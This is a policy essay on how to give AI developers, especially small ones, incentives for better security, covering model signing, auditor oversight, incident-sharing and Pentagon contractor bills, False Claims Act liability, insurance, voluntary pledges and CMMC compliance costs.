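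Cloud companies have more power to set conditions because their customers pay them and they choose which models to offer. A cloud company could check each model's signature once for all its customers and decline to list a model whose developer wouldn't sign it. Signing would take the developer very little work, but the cloud company's check would have no effect on people who download the model elsewhere.

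### Who checks the auditors?

An outside audit can make a developer's claims believable, but the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that gives many developers failing results may lose business, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

Two California bills from 2025 tried to address parts of this. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, and would have had the agency collect complaints about them.

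SB 813's original design gave developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The scheme's value would therefore have depended on the state's willingness to withdraw approval from weak certifiers. Protecting developers from lawsuits could also leave people harmed by a certified model without compensation. AB 1405 would have been cheaper and easier to introduce, but a register shows only who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, not whether the auditor could find a serious flaw. Neither bill would do much to make a developer improve if it has no customers in California and no plans to be audited.

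### Sharing news of incidents

Small developers would gain most from other companies' warnings because they have few people to look for attacks themselves. The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared five days after attackers tampered with the security scanner Trivy. A warning during those five days could have led LiteLLM's staff to cancel the stolen password.

A company that reports a breach risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to others. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a voluntary way for American companies and the government to exchange information about threats. It expired on 30 January 2026, and in April Congress was still considering whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

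One of two proposals for new channels at the Pentagon is a programme for tracking AI incidents and flaws across the department. It is part of the House of Representatives' defence bill for fiscal 2027. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed the bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but that the Senate had not begun to debate its own version.

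The other proposal is S. 5601, which a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced in September. It would require large AI contractors to report thefts, sabotage and similar incidents, within 72 hours if the incident posed an acute risk to national security. They would also have to describe how they vet staff and protect model weights, and confirm the information every 90 days. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, the Pentagon would also publish voluntary guidance for these contractors.

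S. 5601 would mainly cover companies that already have security teams. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would apply to contractors that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and have either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. Smaller developers would benefit only if the Pentagon shared what it learned, but the reported provisions send incident notices to Congress, not to other companies.

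### Making security cheaper

In the example at the start, the developer itself would gain $50,000 a year by halving its risk. If shared tools cut the cost of that protection from $300,000 to $40,000, the developer would buy it without any law or contract requiring it to.

Some of these tools already exist, such as Sigstore's free signing service. The 2026 defence act also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, which could save small developers some research. But companies would still need someone to monitor their servers overnight, and a team with no security specialist may not have time to follow the guidance.

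At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the heads of two small defence contractors proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could handle sensitive information without building their own protected systems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Witnesses also asked for help with assessment costs.

A shared workspace would also suit small AI developers. It could keep their unreleased weights on monitored servers and control who could publish them. But it would put many developers' secrets in one place, so a single break-in could expose all of them. That might still be better than 50 companies with unguarded laptops, if the operator kept each developer's files separate.

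### Liability and insurance

The US False Claims Act lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. This gives contractors some reason to assess their own security honestly, because they may have to pay if they lie. In November 2026 two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had neglected required security controls and submitted inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government didn't allege that anyone had broken in.

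If honest compliance costs $200,000 and a false claim could cost $13 million, even a 2% chance of getting caught makes lying more expensive, with an expected loss of $260,000. But for a company with only $1 million to lose, the expected loss is $20,000, and the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 20% before honesty was cheaper. Large penalties therefore have the least effect on the small companies that are likely to have the weakest security.

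The act also applies only where government money is involved. Someone who downloads a free model usually has no contract with its developer beyond a licence, and standard open-source licences disclaim responsibility for harm.

Insurers can pay claims that would bankrupt a small developer, and they can charge less to customers with better security. A business that requires its suppliers to have insurance also gets an outside opinion on them. But insurers need to know which precautions reduce breaches, and there is very little data on that for AI developers.

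Risk from shared components is harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 developers, each with a 5% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If their risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year and would hardly ever face more than 75. If the whole risk comes from one package that all of them use, the insurer has no claims in most years but a 5% chance each year of paying out $1 billion. Insurers might respond by excluding such events, which would leave developers without cover for the kind of attack that spread through LiteLLM.

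### Do voluntary pledges work?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could make a real difference at xAI, which the AI Safety Index graded far below the frontier labs. But the accord is voluntary, and breaking it would not be illegal. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not sign.

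Reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios notes that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

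A promise to pause is also much harder to keep than a promise to secure a server. The reviewers' finding is therefore better evidence of what companies do when a pledge threatens their market position than of whether they will hire an auditor. Companies may be more likely to keep the accord's commitments because these are easier to meet. Customers will have little way of knowing whether companies have kept them unless the auditors' findings become public.

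Public rankings put some pressure on companies without requiring commitments from them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says companies showed almost no interest in its survey at first, but more than half answered the latest one. However, a company can answer a survey without fixing any security flaws. It may also ignore a ranking it thinks is unfair. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

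### Would requirements favour large companies?

Security requirements can drive small companies out of a market. At the November hearing, Lyndon Lattie said his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a CMMC assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. A company with 500 employees could pay five times as much and spend only $2,000 per employee. Lattie was asking for relief, but the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has also said that CMMC hit smaller businesses "inappropriately hard".

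The Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, warns that AI is widening this gap, because small suppliers can't afford defences based on the strongest models while state-backed attackers can use those models to attack them.

Lattie wanted the government to keep its standards but identify more precisely what needs protecting, since contractors often have to secure a whole package of documents when only a small part is sensitive. An open-weight developer could benefit from the same approach, because after a release its most important assets may be one publishing account and the computers that can use it. The approach helps a closed developer less, because nobody can remove the sensitive parts of a model's weights and leave the model usable. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturer, said at the hearing that the same is true of engineering drawings.

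A lack of security requirements also favours large companies. Buyers that can't judge security tend to choose a company they know, so a small developer with good security may gain from an affordable certificate that buyers trust.

### Would certificates reward paperwork?

Davies has said of CMMC that "compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment describes a company on one day. If assessors came once a year, a flaw that appeared at a random time would exist for six months on average before the next visit. The ILC settlement partly supports this objection. Some of the allegations concerned paperwork, namely missing plans and inaccurate assessments, but others were that the companies had failed to put security controls in place.

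The Internet Security Alliance says CMMC never measured results, and it wants a certification scheme for AI that does. A buyer could ask how long a developer takes to cancel a leaked key, and LiteLLM would have done badly on that measure in 2026. Such measures are harder to satisfy with a well-written document, but companies would soon concentrate on whatever the buyer measured and might neglect the rest.

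### Do bans give up influence?

Section 1532 bars DeepSeek from Pentagon work even if it signs its models and protects its accounts, so it gives the company no reason to do either. This probably matters little, because the Pentagon was never likely to be an important customer for DeepSeek. The ban also responds to a fear that the Chinese government could order a company to alter its model. Better security wouldn't remove that fear, because a secure release process would still deliver the altered model to users.

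That argument is weaker for ordinary businesses, which worry more about criminals than about foreign governments. MacCarthy proposes making American safety rules a condition of entering the US market. This would keep some influence over Chinese developers, because a company could stay in the market by following the rules. The Pentagon could do something similar with the companies that section 1532 leaves to its judgement, by publishing what they would have to change to avoid exclusion.
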